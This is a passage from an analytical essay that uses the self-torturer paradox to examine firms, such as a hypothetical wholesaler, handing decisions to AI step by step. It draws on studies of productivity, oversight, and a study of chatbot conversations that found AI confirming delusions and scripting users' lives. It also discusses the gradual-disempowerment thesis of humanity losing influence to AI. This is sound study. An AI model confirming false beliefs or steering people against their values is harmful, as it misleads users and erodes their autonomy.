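Voorhoeve and Binmore have another explanation. People often choose between complicated options by ignoring the respects in which they are similar and comparing the rest. Two adjacent settings are similar in pain but different in money, so people choose by the money. When they compare the first setting with the last, the pain is no longer similar, and they choose by that instead. The psychologist Amos Tversky led experimental subjects into cyclic preferences in this way. When he told them their preferences were cyclic, they typically thought they had made a mistake somewhere.

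A firm is in a better position than Barry to turn down such an offer. Suppose the wholesaler's optimum is p = 0.36, and the next handover would save $95 a week of a buyer's time but cost $100 a week in missed mistakes. The saving is more visible, since the buyer goes home earlier on Thursdays. But both amounts are in dollars, so an accountant has no reason to ignore the $100 just because it comes from occasional bad orders. Pain and money have no common unit. The comparison is also harder for someone who hands over decisions about their own life, if they value making those decisions for its own sake.

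### The optimum as a blurred zone

Even if the dial has a best setting, it seems incredible that 412, for example, should be the right place to stop and 413 one too many. Elson thinks this is the same difficulty as in the paradox of the heap, or sorites. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but anyone who accepts this for every grain must eventually call five grains a heap. The usual diagnosis is that the claim is false for some grain, though which one is either indeterminate or unknowable.

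Tenenbaum and Raffman had rejected this reading in a footnote. They argue that the self-torturer asks at each step whether a little more pain is worth $10,000, not whether he has crossed the border between bearable and unbearable pain. Elson replies that this question can also have a blurred border. Early steps on the dial are clearly worth taking and late ones are clearly mistakes, but between them is a zone where it is unclear whether the optimum lies ahead or behind. The self-torturer should stop somewhere in that zone, and no setting in it is clearly better than another.

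Elson contrasts the self-torturer with a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path. In a version with exact numbers, a cairn takes 15 stones, each stone takes half an hour, and ten hours remain before dark. The shepherd, who likes television, should watch it for two and a half hours and then start. A shepherd who has waited too long should keep watching, since a partial cairn is useless. A self-torturer who has gone too far has no such reason to continue, because every further step makes him worse off.

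The wholesaler has aims of both kinds. It wants its staff to catch as many mistakes as possible, and every percentage point lost counts against that aim, whether it is lost early or late. It may also want to be able to trade for a week without the AI if the system fails. That ability resembles the cairn. Nobody can name the handover that destroys it, but at some stage the firm clearly no longer has it, and further handovers then do no more harm in that respect. A firm that has passed this stage without noticing therefore has one less reason to stop.

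In a 2016 post, Chappell objects to giving borders like this any weight. He argues that it would be absurd to prefer an increase from 0 to 19 points of pain over an increase from 19 to 25 just because the second takes a life out of the category "relatively pain-free". That seems right about pain, but for the wholesaler, crossing the border has consequences of its own, because a firm that cannot fill its customers' orders for a week may lose those customers for good.

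### The smoker and the rare disaster

Tenenbaum and Raffman's most troublesome example for the standard theory is a smoker who enjoys each cigarette but does not think any number of them would make up for lung cancer. They distinguish two ways smoking might cause the disease. If each cigarette adds a little damage to the lungs, the smoker resembles the self-torturer, and the argument about frequencies may help the smoker find a place to stop. But if each cigarette instead carries a small, independent risk of starting a cancer, the smoker faces an identical choice every time, with the same pleasure and the same risk.

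On this second account, there is no optimum in the middle. If the first cigarette is worth the risk, so is every later one. Standard theory therefore seems to permit only never smoking or always smoking. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this hard to accept, since someone who smokes a few cigarettes and then quits does not seem irrational. They raise the same problem about a parent who skips the child's car seat on one short trip.

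Gradual loss of skill is like the accumulating damage. Rare, serious mistakes by an AI are closer to the independent risks. Suppose that each decision the wholesaler's AI makes alone has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruining the firm, perhaps because the AI extends enormous credit to a fraudulent customer. One handover covers two decisions a week, or 104 a year, and adds about one chance in a thousand of ruin per year. With all 200 weekly decisions in the AI's hands, the yearly risk is

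1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,400 ≈ 9.9%,

and over ten years it reaches about 65%. If the risk and the benefit are the same for every handover, the firm cannot justify stopping halfway by pointing to the risk.

Experience would not help much either. To be 95% confident that the true rate of disaster was below 1 in 100,000, the firm would need about 300,000 decisions without one. At 200 decisions a week, that would take almost 29 years.

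But real decisions differ from one another more than cigarettes do. A bad lemon order wastes some lemons, whereas a bad credit decision can cost a year's profit. The firm therefore has a reason to stop that the smoker lacks, and it can hand over the lemon orders but keep the credit decisions. The mistakes may also not be independent. If one AI makes all the credit decisions, a single flaw could produce forty bad loans in the same week. A firm that could survive one bad loan might not survive forty, in which case the later handovers are more dangerous than the first and there is again an optimal point to stop.

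### Comparing with the starting point

Budolfson advises continuing until one can tell that the optimum has passed, which assumes there is some way to tell. Suppose the wholesaler regularly gives its buyers a batch of orders with planted errors. Before the first handover they find 90% of the errors, and each handover lowers that share by half a percentage point, so they find 85% after ten.

How many planted errors would reveal the decline? A common standard is 5% significance and 80% power. This means that the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and detects a real difference of the given size 80% of the time. If a and b are the two shares, the number of test cases at each level is roughly

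n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)².

The difference between the shares appears squared in the denominator, so small differences are extremely expensive to detect.

| Levels compared | Share of planted errors found | Test cases at each level |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0 and p = 0.01 | 90% and 89.5% | about 58,000 |
| p = 0 and p = 0.10 | 90% and 85% | about 680 |
| p = 0 and p = 0.20 | 90% and 80% | about 200 |
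| p = 0 and p = 0.40 | 90% and 70% | about 60 |

At twenty planted errors a week, the firm would need almost 56 years to collect 58,000 cases at a single level, so in practice it will never measure the effect of one handover. But collecting 680 cases is feasible, especially if the buyers work through them in a few large batches.

A firm can test its buyers carefully and still miss a decline if it compares each week's result only with the week before. Suppose it makes one handover a week and tests the buyers on 680 planted errors every week. Each comparison has only about a 6% chance of showing a significant difference, and some of those differences would suggest that the buyers had improved. The manager could truthfully report no significant change week after week while the share of errors the buyers caught fell from 90% to 40%. If the manager compared the same results with the first week,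 the decline would be clear within a few months.

Voorhoeve and Binmore recommend much the same to the self-torturer. He should compare each setting with 0 rather than with its neighbour. For each one, he should ask how much money he would need to receive at 0 to be indifferent between staying there and moving to that setting, with its pain and its earnings. He should take the settings in an order that keeps similar ones apart. If the move to 11 is worth $60,000 to him and he would pay $50,000 to avoid the move to 749, then 11 is the better setting. The method works badly for settings close to 0, so for those they suggest a more distant point of comparison.

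Comparing with the start also lets the firm estimate the average effect of steps it could never measure individually. If the share falls by 20 points over forty handovers, each handover lowered it by half a point on average, even if no weekly test detected a change. The average does not show which handovers caused the fall, and the 26th, when the staff's work changed from deciding to approving, may have lowered the share by more than half a point.

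Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a variant of the self-torturer who forgets all the earlier steps. He believes an accident caused his pain, and he has no reason to expect further offers. He seems perfectly rational when he accepts one more increment, even though he is on his way to agony. A firm can get into the same position without anyone forgetting. A purchasing manager who joins at p = 0.4 sees buyers who find 70% of planted errors, takes that as normal, and judges the next handover against it. The manager can compare the buyers with the original 90% only if somebody measured and recorded it before the first handover.

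## Whether each further handover pays as much as the last

The self-torturer receives $10,000 at every step. As Budolfson notes, each payment is worth less to him as he gets richer, so even if the pain grows evenly, some step eventually harms him more than the money benefits him. Chappell's *Self-Torturers without Diminishing Marginal Value* (2016) avoids this complication by replacing the money with a short burst of euphoria, which the self-torturer could enjoy as much on the last day as on the first.

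A firm's reward for delegating is less regular than the self-torturer's. It can shrink, grow, or jump from one handover to the next, and the firm can misjudge it. A firm with competitors may also lose money by not delegating further.

### When the easy decisions go first

A sensible firm starts with the decisions that the AI handles well and that take up a lot of staff time. Suppose the wholesaler's first handover saves $275 a week in buyers' time, and each later one saves $5 less than the one before until there is nothing left to save. Every handover also costs $100 a week in missed mistakes. For the first 56 handovers, handover number k then changes the firm's weekly profit by

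(280 − 5k) − 100 = 180 − 5k dollars,

and each one after that loses $100.

| Handover | Staff time saved per week | Cost of missed mistakes per week | Net effect | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $275 | $100 | +$175 | $175 |
| 20th | $180 | $100 | +$80 | $2,550 |
| 36th | $100 | $100 | $0 | $3,150 |
| 37th | $95 | $100 | −$5 | $3,145 |
| 56th | $0 | $100 | −$100 | $2,100 |
| 77th | $0 | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

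The wholesaler should stop at the 36th handover. This isn't puzzling, because a wholesaler that knows these figures prefers 0.36 to 0.37, so its preferences never form a cycle as the self-torturer's do. Another handover would leave it worse off, as would renting a third warehouse.

A shrinking reward would not by itself stop someone who saw no downside to each step, because even a dollar would then be a reason to take it. A manager who counts only the hours saved would carry on to the 55th handover, but even this manager would stop there, with $2,200 a week still in hand. The self-torturer has no such stopping point, because his last step pays as much as his first.

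A further handover can even take more time than it saves. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers who use coding agents, collected 67 answers about where they had lost time. About half described wrong or poor output, 21% instructing and steering the agent, and 18% checking its work. One respondent described a point past which prompting and reviewing take longer than they save. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. Starting to use AI raised developers' output there by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the rise was about 12%, which could be due to chance. If the company had started with its newer code, its gains would have shrunk as it moved on to older code.

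Returns may not shrink if the wholesaler starts by handing over the decisions its staff find easy, because AI may help more with other decisions. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) gave a random selection of 673 German IT apprentices access to AI. The gains tended to be larger on tasks where apprentices did worst without it, and reached 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks beyond their training. In *Faster, Higher, Stronger?*, an experiment with 128 knowledge workers, Klier (2026) found that AI made people faster at all three tasks but lowered the quality of their work on the task of acquiring knowledge. The wholesaler can therefore count on shrinking returns only if it knows beforehand where AI will help most.

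### When the last check goes

Checking can make the reward for handing over one more step jump. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps, some of which an AI carries out in an unbroken chain. A person checks only the end of the chain, so checking takes the same effort however long the chain is.

Say a lemon order has three steps: forecasting demand, choosing a grower and setting the quantity. The AI does the first and last, and a buyer spends three minutes checking each. The buyer chooses the grower in two minutes, so the order takes eight minutes of the buyer's time. Considered alone, the choice of grower should stay with the buyer, because checking the AI's choice would take longer than making it. But if the AI takes over this step too, a single check covers all three and the buyer's time drops to three minutes.

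Longer chains fail more often. If the AI gets each step right with probability q, and the buyer must check again after each failure, the expected times in minutes are

3/q + 2 + 3/q with the buyer in the middle, and 3/q³ for the full chain.

At q = 0.98, the full chain takes about 3.2 minutes, compared with 8.1 when the buyer stays in the middle. At q = 0.5, it takes 24 minutes, compared with 14. The two arrangements take the same time at about q = 0.64, so an improvement from 0.5 to 0.6 would leave the buyer in the middle, while one from 0.6 to 0.7 would remove the buyer. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect better AI to change little for a while and then a lot at once. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) also find that automation happens in jumps, and that a firm may have to automate several tasks together before any of them pays. In their model, handing over one task also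 gives workers more time for the rest, which can make the remaining human work more valuable.

For the wholesaler, the jump comes at the 51st handover, when the AI stops waiting for approval. A hundred approvals at three minutes each take five hours a week. If an hour costs the firm $50, this handover saves $250 a week on top of the usual $25, which is as much as the first one saved. A manager who had watched the reward shrink to $30 would be offered far more at the step where the firm gives up its last check before the AI acts. Whether to accept depends on what the approvals still catch. If they stop mistakes worth $300 a week, they save more than the $250 they cost.

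Human steps limit much of what firms could gain from AI in software, so firms have a strong incentive to remove them. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, which found that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and of releases by 30%. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of code changes tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The share of changes that the company later had to reverse did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

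### When the AI keeps improving

Unlike the self-torturer, whose offer never improves, a firm gets a better offer as it delegates more work to AI. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI's share of the company's new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and then to 75%. Google also completed one complex code migration six times faster than it could have a year earlier.

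If a better AI cuts the wholesaler's cost of missed mistakes from $100 to $60 per handover, the best stopping point moves from the 36th handover to the 44th. A firm that stopped at 36 last year and continues this year is responding to new facts, which the self-torturer never gets. The prospect of a better AI is a weaker reason to continue now. A handover that loses money today may be profitable next year, but the firm can wait until then and avoid paying for the mistakes in between.

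Practice can also increase the gain from a handover. He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026, a period in which their company set a goal of doubling its output of code changes. Average monthly output per active developer rose from 21 changes to 44. A developer's output went up by about 12% on first using AI, and the estimated gain reached 51% after three months and 99% after nine. A firm that judged a handover by its first month would have underestimated its benefit. But the developers chose when and how much to use AI, and He and colleagues' more cautious estimate of the overall gain is 46%. They also could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models. When they tested a made-up release date in a month without a new model, its apparent effect was as large as that of the real dates.

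Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on its main AI tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while code changes per developer rose by about 70%. Its output graph alone would therefore have made the return on using more AI look better than it was.

### What people believe they gain

The people doing the work are usually the ones asked how much a handover helps, and they can misjudge it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their projects. They supplied 246 real tasks of about two hours each and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers expected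 AI to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

The developers were working on code they knew extremely well, which left the AI less to contribute, and fewer than half had used the main tool before. The tools are also old now. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. These ten took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers an estimated 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges included a slowdown.

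METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do unaided. So newer tools have probably turned the slowdown into a gain, but they have also made the gain harder to measure. If a firm asked its staff to work as they did before the first handover, to compare the results, they could also refuse.

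Self-reported gains from AI have meanwhile grown. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who gave a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast. When asked about the value of their work, they gave medians of only 1.4 to 2 times. METR attributes this gap to people using AI for extra tasks that are quick to do but not worth much, such as building a dashboard that nobody needed. If the wholesaler's AI produces forty price comparisons a day that no buyer would have asked for, the hours it supposedly saves on them are worth nothing.

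People may also overestimate AI's time savings more as they use it. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 people on tasks that take less than five minutes, such as finding a spelling mistake. People expected a chatbot to save 56 seconds per task, but the measured saving was under 8 seconds and could be due to chance. On the easiest tasks, the chatbot made them 10 seconds slower. In the last experiment, people who first had to do two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who first worked alone. Those who started with AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. This was all within one session, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts for months.

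If the manager's overestimate grew with each handover, the reward could seem constant, like the self-torturer's. Suppose each handover saves the wholesaler $5 less than the last, but the manager's overestimate grows by $5. The manager then sees a saving of $280 every time, all the way to p = 1, and the reward never seems too small. If the overestimate were instead a steady $50, the manager would stop at the 46th handover, and the firm would lose $275 a week compared with stopping at the 36th.

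People sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites a trial in which programmers finished a small, self-contained task 56% faster with AI but estimated their gain at about 35%. Still, Wittig's review of research on coding assistants, *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), found positive effects more often in people's perceptions than in objective measurements.

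Counting how much people use AI is no better. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send an AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Employees met the target partly by padding, and 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work. When the company halved the target, employees sent 30% fewer queries, almost entirely by cutting repeated and unrelated ones, and its sales staff sold 7% more.

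### When rivals keep going

The self-torturer has no competitors, so his money and comfort stay as they are if he leaves the dial alone. But the wholesaler may lose business by declining the next handover. If a rival's AI grants credit to a new restaurant within a minute and the wholesaler takes two days, some restaurants will go to the rival.

Suppose two wholesalers have the same costs and savings as in the first table. For each handover that one makes beyond the other, it takes $50 a week in profit from its rival. The 37th handover by itself loses $5 a week, but declining it when the rival accepts loses $50. Continuing is then reasonable up to the 46th handover, where the handover's own loss reaches $50. The table shows the wholesaler's weekly gain from delegation.

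| | Rival stops at 36 | Rival goes on to 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler stops at 36 | $3,150 | $2,650 |
| Wholesaler goes on to 46 | $3,375 | $2,875 |

Whatever the rival does, the wholesaler earns more by going on, and the same is true of the rival. So both go on, and each ends up with $2,875 when it could have had $3,150. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Neither firm has cyclic preferences, since each prefers more money to less. The self-torturer could save himself by deciding to stop and keeping to it, but a wholesaler that does so alone gets $2,650, the worst result in the table. Budolfson compares self-torture to pollution that harms only the person who is paid for it. When many firms pollute, each keeps its own profit while others bear much of the harm, which is why governments tax or limit emissions instead of relying on each firm's restraint. A limit on unchecked credit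 decisions that applied to both wholesalers would work similarly. Writers who warn of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose their influence to AI little by little, see this kind of competition as one of its causes.

The table leaves out customers, who may benefit from the race if it brings them lower prices or faster credit. The wholesaler should also check whether there is a race. The study that MIT Sloan describes found that AI tools led to more releases in popular app stores, but to no corresponding rise in downloads or user reviews. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports that managers' optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity, so a rival's claims about its own gains are poor evidence of them. Before making a handover it would otherwise refuse, the wholesaler could ask former restaurant customers why they left.

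## Whether full delegation is clearly worse than none

It is easy to believe that the self-torturer would give back all his money to return to 0, because he ends up in great pain. A firm whose AI makes every decision is not obviously worse off than it would be with no delegation. If full delegation is better than none, the wholesaler could still delegate past its best stopping point, but it would lose only part of what it had gained.

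Whether full delegation is clearly worse than none depends on what the principal cares about. The principal could judge delegation by the quality of the results, exposure to rare disasters, how much it values control for its own sake, or the effects on other people. The same settings can rank differently under these four standards.

### Quality of results

In the earlier example, every handover costs $100 a week in missed mistakes, while the saving in staff time shrinks from $275 to nothing. By the hundredth handover, the firm saves $7,700 a week in staff time, but the mistakes cost it $10,000. The firm is $2,300 a week worse off than without AI, so Quinn's condition holds. But the result changes quickly if the AI makes fewer mistakes.

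| Weekly cost of missed mistakes per handover | Best stopping point | Weekly gain at that point | Weekly gain at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | p = 0.36 | $3,150 | −$2,300 |
| $77 | p = 0.40 | $4,020 | $0 |
| $60 | p = 0.44 | $4,730 | $1,700 |
| $20 | p = 0.52 | $6,630 | $5,700 |

Full delegation is worse than none only if the mistakes cost more than $77 per handover. In every row the best setting lies between the extremes, because handovers from the 56th on save no staff time. In the last row, though, delegating fully is only a mild mistake, since the firm gives up just $930 a week compared with the best setting. If the AI made fewer mistakes than the buyers, each handover would improve the results, and p = 1 would be the best setting.

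A middle setting is not automatically a good compromise, either. The wholesaler can delegate halfway by giving the AI half of the decisions, or by having a buyer review each of the AI's answers. Reviewing can produce worse results than either the buyer or the AI would alone. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025), a philosophical analysis of AI that advises people on decisions, traces this to a lack of warning signs. A radiologist running an MRI scanner can see when the patient stops holding their breath, and pause the scan. Someone using an AI system often knows only how accurate it is in general, so they can't tell which answers to question. Buijsman and colleagues cite experiments in which people rejected good advice from an AI, and others in which they followed bad advice.

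Suppose the AI gets 95 of 100 orders right and a buyer working alone gets 90. The buyer reviews the AI's orders, corrects two of the five wrong ones, and makes eight of the right ones wrong. The firm gets 89 correct orders. It would do better to let the AI decide alone, and better still to split the orders according to who handles each kind well.

### Rare disasters

The firm can learn little about disasters from an average week. In an earlier example, each decision the AI made alone had a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruining the wholesaler, so the yearly risk at p = 1 was about 9.9%. But buyers can ruin a firm too. If each of their decisions had a 1 in 400,000 chance of doing so, the yearly risk at p = 0 would be about 2.6%, and full delegation would add 7.3 percentage points.

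In the $60 row of the table, full delegation brings in $1,700 a week, or $88,400 a year. On average, this gain outweighs the added risk if ruin costs the owner less than about $1.2 million. Even then, an owner who has borrowed against the family home might refuse, and that would not seem irrational. But if the AI's rate fell to one in a million, the yearly risk at p = 1 would be about 1%, and the cautious owner would have a reason to delegate everything.

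So this standard doesn't settle the matter by itself, and the figures it needs are hard to get. Lenders have long experience of how often wholesalers run by people go bankrupt, but nothing comparable for wholesalers run entirely by AI.

The lack of warning signs matters more here than it does for ordinary mistakes. Buijsman and colleagues contrast the Boeing 737 Max, whose pilots did not know what was failing or how to correct it, with most cockpit automation, for which pilots memorize what to do when a particular light comes on. At the wholesaler's endpoint nobody reads the AI's reports, so even a clear warning would reach no one. A firm that worries mainly about ruin therefore has good reason to stop before the 76th handover, when the AI stops reporting, even if its ordinary results would be a little better if it didn't pay someone to read the reports.

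### What people will pay to keep a decision

Some people want to decide for themselves even when someone else would do as well. In *The Control Premium* (2014), Owens, Grossman and Fackler had people bet on whether they themselves or a partner would answer a quiz question correctly. If participants had cared only about money, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, based on their own estimates of who was more likely to be right. They did so 64.9% of the time, and the average participant gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to stay in control.

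In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Bartling, Fehr and Herz found the point at which each participant was indifferent between making a choice and leaving it to another person. They then asked the same participants to value the two resulting gambles as lotteries with no decision attached. Most put a higher value on the gamble that came with giving up the choice. Since they had been indifferent before, they must have been willing to accept a worse gamble to decide for themselves.

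Premiums of this size could make full delegation worse than none. If each of the wholesaler's 200 weekly decisions earns $100 on average, a premium of 8% to 15% is worth $8 to $15 per decision, or $1,600 to $3,000 a week. In the $60 row, full delegation gains $1,700 a week. After subtracting the premium, it is $100 a week better than no delegation at the low end of the range and $1,300 worse at the high end. The premium affects partial delegation much less. At $15 per decision, the best stopping point moves only from p = 0.44 to p = 0.38, where the owner is still $3,515 a week ahead after subtracting the value of the control given up.

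Betting on a quiz is very different from ordering lemons for a year, and the participants were giving up control to people, not to an AI. The premium also depends on an individual valuing control. A woman who built up the wholesaler herself may love setting prices, but the shareholders of a large company presumably care about the price of tinned chickpeas only for the profit. For them, this standard adds little to the first two. It matters most when someone hands over decisions about their own life.

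### Giving up one kind of control to gain another

Even someone who cares a great deal about control may have reason to delegate. Buijsman and colleagues define autonomy as the ability to decide and act on values that are significantly one's own. This requires competence, such as the capacity for planning and self-control, and authenticity, which means that the values are the person's own and not the product of illegitimate influence. They point out that people often give up autonomy in one task and gain autonomy overall. A programmer who can no longer write code unaided but produces better code with an AI than they ever did alone may have lost nothing that matters.

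The wholesaler's owner could be in the same position. If she stops choosing lemon growers and setting the price of olive oil, she has time to decide whether to open a second depot or whether to sell to schools. She makes fewer decisions by the count that defines p, but she has more say over what becomes of her business.

Buijsman and colleagues limit this argument themselves. They find losing autonomy over decisions and values much more troubling than losing it over coding or mental arithmetic. For the wholesaler, how troubling full delegation is therefore depends on which decisions p includes. Its 200 weekly decisions concern purchasing, pricing and credit, so at p = 1 the owner can still decide what the firm is for and whether to sell it. If p also included those choices, p = 1 would be more worrying, because she would own a firm that pursued aims she had not chosen, however well it was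 run.

The setting that gives a person the most control may also lie between the extremes, because making every small decision leaves little time for the large ones, and delegating every decision leaves the person with no control.

### How people rate conversations that take over their decisions

People already hand personal decisions to chatbots, and in *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that this leaves them worse off. They examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest but is short of time might ask an AI to write their objection to a building project. If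 they submit text that misstates their view, they have acted against their values, even though they were able to write the objection themselves.

On this definition, delegation is not harmful in itself. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone or losing a skill does not necessarily disempower a person. Their example is a navigator who can no longer steer by the stars but has GPS.

Because the researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person values, they mostly measured the potential for harm. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed delusions or made things up, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health and wellness, and under 1% of those about software. This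 difference fits the view that some decisions are worse to delegate than others, but it arises partly because the classification did not count help with purely technical tasks as a distortion of the user's actions.

In some of the relationship conversations, the AI wrote nearly everything the user said to another person, including the emojis, and specified how many hours to wait before replying. Other conversations covered most of the user's life, with one group of users asking the AI what to do before virtually every action, including whether to "shower or eat first". That is probably as close as anyone has come to p = 1 in private life. It is hard to say whether these people would have been better off at p = 0. About a quarter of the users who relied heavily on the AI had no working support from other people, either because it was absent or because they had rejected it, so their alternative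 to the AI may have been no help at all.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for harm that had already happened. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some had sent a partner or relative a message the AI wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Both percentages are probably too low, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

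The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a thumbs up more often than average, as did conversations in which users had already come to believe something false. Ratings fell well below average only when users had acted or judged against their own values, and users often expressed regret in those conversations.

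The self-torturer at 1,000 wants to go back, and some people in these conversations also wanted to undo what they had done. But most of those who had taken up a conspiracy theory went on believing it, so they would have seen no reason to go back, and some had already lost money or ended relationships over it. Whether people want to go back is therefore an unreliable test of whether they ended up somewhere bad, especially if delegation also changes what they want.

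There are several reasons to treat the ratings with care. People who rate conversations are not typical users, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that left the decision to them. Claude models did the classifying, and although over 95% of their labels came within one level of a human's, that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that the high ratings might reflect a lasting wish to defer rather than a short-sighted one.

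### When everyone reaches the endpoint

The case for a bad endpoint is strongest when it rests on delegation's effects on other people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes this case without assuming that an AI seizes power or turns on its user.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
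2. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at more of this work, competition pushes people out of it.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them, and people lose the means to insist, such as withdrawing their labour.
4. Losses in one area weaken people in the others. Those with economic power can use it to shape politics and culture, for example, so people who lose their economic role also find it harder to defend their interests through the state.

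By the end of this process, humanity as a whole may have permanently lost its influence. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, add an earlier stage in which people who work with AI outcompete people who work alone. If these teams work faster or more cheaply, but their output consistently departs from what their human members value, important work could drift away from human values while people are still doing some of it.

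If Kulveit and colleagues are right, universal delegation could be a disaster even if each AI made excellent decisions for its own principal. The wholesaler's AI might buy lemons flawlessly and still help create a world where nobody needs the wholesaler's former staff.

One objection is that the thesis overstates how well institutions serve people today. The thesis starts from the claim that institutions are fairly well aligned with human preferences, though Kulveit and colleagues add that they do not mean institutions are just or satisfy everyone. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), analysed 1,779 policy questions in the United States from 1981 to 2002. When a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. If ordinary people have little influence to begin with,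 they have less of it to lose, and full delegation is not so much worse than none.

This objection does not make the outlook much more comforting. Institutions that already fail to correct known problems are unlikely to notice in time that people are becoming too dependent on AI. Even a government that ignores most of what its citizens want still needs them healthy and educated enough to work. If it no longer needed their work, their already poor situation could become much worse.

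Another objection is that people do not hold power only through their work. Governments court pensioners, whose labour no employer needs, because pensioners vote. A society could in principle let AI do all the work and keep votes and property widely spread among its people. But votes and property are worth something only while courts, police and officials uphold them. At present those are people, many of whom have parents who draw a pension. If AI systems took over these jobs too, the value of votes and property would depend on whose instructions the systems followed.

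A more hopeful reply is that a good AI would warn its principal and help the principal keep its influence. That might protect someone from their own mistakes. It would do less for a wholesaler that fully understands the danger but will lose its customers if it alone holds back from delegating.

### Who gets the money and who gets the pain

The self-torturer gets both the money and the pain. With delegation, one person can get the benefit while others bear the harm, so an endpoint that is good for each principal individually can be bad for them as a group.

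Suppose 1,000 firms could each gain $1,700 a week from full delegation, but each firm that does it costs every one of the 1,000 firms $3 a week, say because people who have lost their wages buy less. The first firm to delegate gains $1,697 after its own $3 loss, while the other firms lose $2,997 in total. If all the firms delegate, each gains $1,700 and loses $3,000, so each is $1,300 a week worse off than if none had begun. Yet no firm would benefit from returning to p = 0 alone, since it would give up $1,700 to save $3.

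Firms that have delegated are still better off than they were at the start as long as no more than 566 have done so. A firm that checked only whether its own full delegation had left it better off would therefore see nothing wrong until more than half of the others had done the same. Unlike in the race between the two wholesalers, the harm also reaches firms that do not compete with one another, so an agreement within one trade would not prevent it.

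The example still makes delegation look better than it is, because it counts only the firms' gains and losses. The people who lost their wages lose much more and receive none of the $1,700. Within the wholesaler, the owner may be delighted with p = 1 while the buyers would give up a great deal to return to p = 0. Asking whether "the firm" would return its gains means asking the owner, who is the least likely to say yes.

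Part of the gain may also go to whoever supplies the AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) quotes an expert who imagines most people delegating their decisions to tools owned by the same two companies. The owners would gain influence over those decisions even though nobody chose to give it to them.

That expert was one of 272 who took part in a Delphi study, in which specialists answer the same questions in several rounds and read one another's anonymous reasons in between. In late 2025 the experts rated 24 risks from AI over the following five years. One was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which includes people handing key decisions to AI and becoming disempowered or mentally weaker as a result. Of the experts, 127 said they had expertise in this risk.

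The experts did not rate loss of agency among the five most severe risks, which were dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. But they gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. Only five risks stayed above 10% with those precautions, and loss of agency was not one of them, so its estimate was between 5% and 10%. One expert, who gave 10% without precautions and 5% with them, cited gradual disempowerment and values becoming locked in as reasons.

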